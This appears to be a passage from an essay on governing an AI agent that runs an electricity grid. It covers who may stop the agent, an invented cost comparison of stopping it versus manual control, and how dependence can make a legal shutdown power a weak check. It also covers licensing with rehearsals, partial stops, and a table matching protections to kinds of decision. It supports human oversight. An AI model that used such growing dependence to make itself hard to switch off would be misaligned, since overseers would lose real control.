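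The power to stop an agent also needs protection from misuse, because an attacker who could trigger the stop remotely could easily disrupt the grid. It may be reasonable to let any controller pause the agent for a few minutes but require two people for a longer stop. A regulator should be able to order a stop against the company's wishes, since a power that only the company holds does not reduce its domination of the patients.

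### When stopping does more harm

A firm that stops a trading program makes fewer trades, but if the grid agent stops, someone else has to take over at once. Danaher's warehouse has the same weakness as the grid, because the workers cannot find anything if the software fails.

Suppose the company discovers a flaw that gives the agent a 1 per cent chance each day of wrongly cutting off a district, which would cost €1 million. The alternative is manual control, under which a mistake could black out both countries and cost €50 million. The table uses invented figures to compare one day under the agent with one day under manual control.

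| Option | Daily chance of failure | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flawed agent running | 1% | €10,000 |
| Manual control by staff who are out of practice | 0.1% | €50,000 |
| Manual control by staff who rehearse every month | 0.01% | €5,000 |

With unpractised staff, stopping the agent costs five times as much as leaving it on, so a sensible regulator would hesitate to order it. Stopping the same agent, with the same flaw, is the better choice when staff are practised. Whether it is reasonable to use the power to stop therefore depends on whether the company paid for staff to practise years earlier.

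This dependence tends to grow without anyone choosing it. The controllers who remember manual operation retire, and the company adds equipment that only the agent can coordinate. After ten years, the company could truthfully tell the regulator that switching the agent off would endanger the public. In republican terms, the legal power to switch it off would then be a weak check, because nobody would dare to use it.

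A regulator can prevent some of this by licensing the agent for a fixed period and renewing the licence only if the company has recently run the grid without it. These rehearsals are also risky, so the company should hold them on mild days with plenty of spare capacity. Partial stops also help. In the example, the company could block the agent from the breakers that supply medical sites and leave it in charge of everything else. This would protect the patients at once, with much less disruption than full manual control.

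### Which protection fits which decision

A grid agent makes many kinds of decision, and no single protection suits them all. The table sorts four of them.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Can people opt out? | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a household's electric car at cheaper hours | Yes, by charging it later | Yes | A right to refuse, with an off switch |
| Setting a higher network charge for one district | Yes, with a refund | No | Explanation and appeal to a person |
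| Cutting power to a factory that sells the right to interrupt its supply | No, the batch in production may be lost | Yes, by not selling the right | Specific consent beforehand, and a way to withdraw it |
| Cutting off a district in an emergency | No | No | Publicly approved priorities, outside limits on the agent, and a tested way to stop it |

Appeals are the main protection in the second row, where a mistake costs money that the company can return with interest. They are nearly useless to the patients in the last row, except to get the clinic onto the protected list before the next emergency. Compensation and an inquiry would still be due after a wrongful cut, but they come too late to protect anyone's autonomy.

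The rows group decisions by their effect on people rather than by the command the agent sends. Opening the same breaker for an hour can spoil dinner in one household and endanger a dialysis patient in another.

People can also move from one row to another. A clinic with a generator that can run its machines for a day can in effect opt out of an emergency cut. If the company pays for that generator, the agent can still cut power to the district when it must, and the patients no longer depend on the agent making the right choice.
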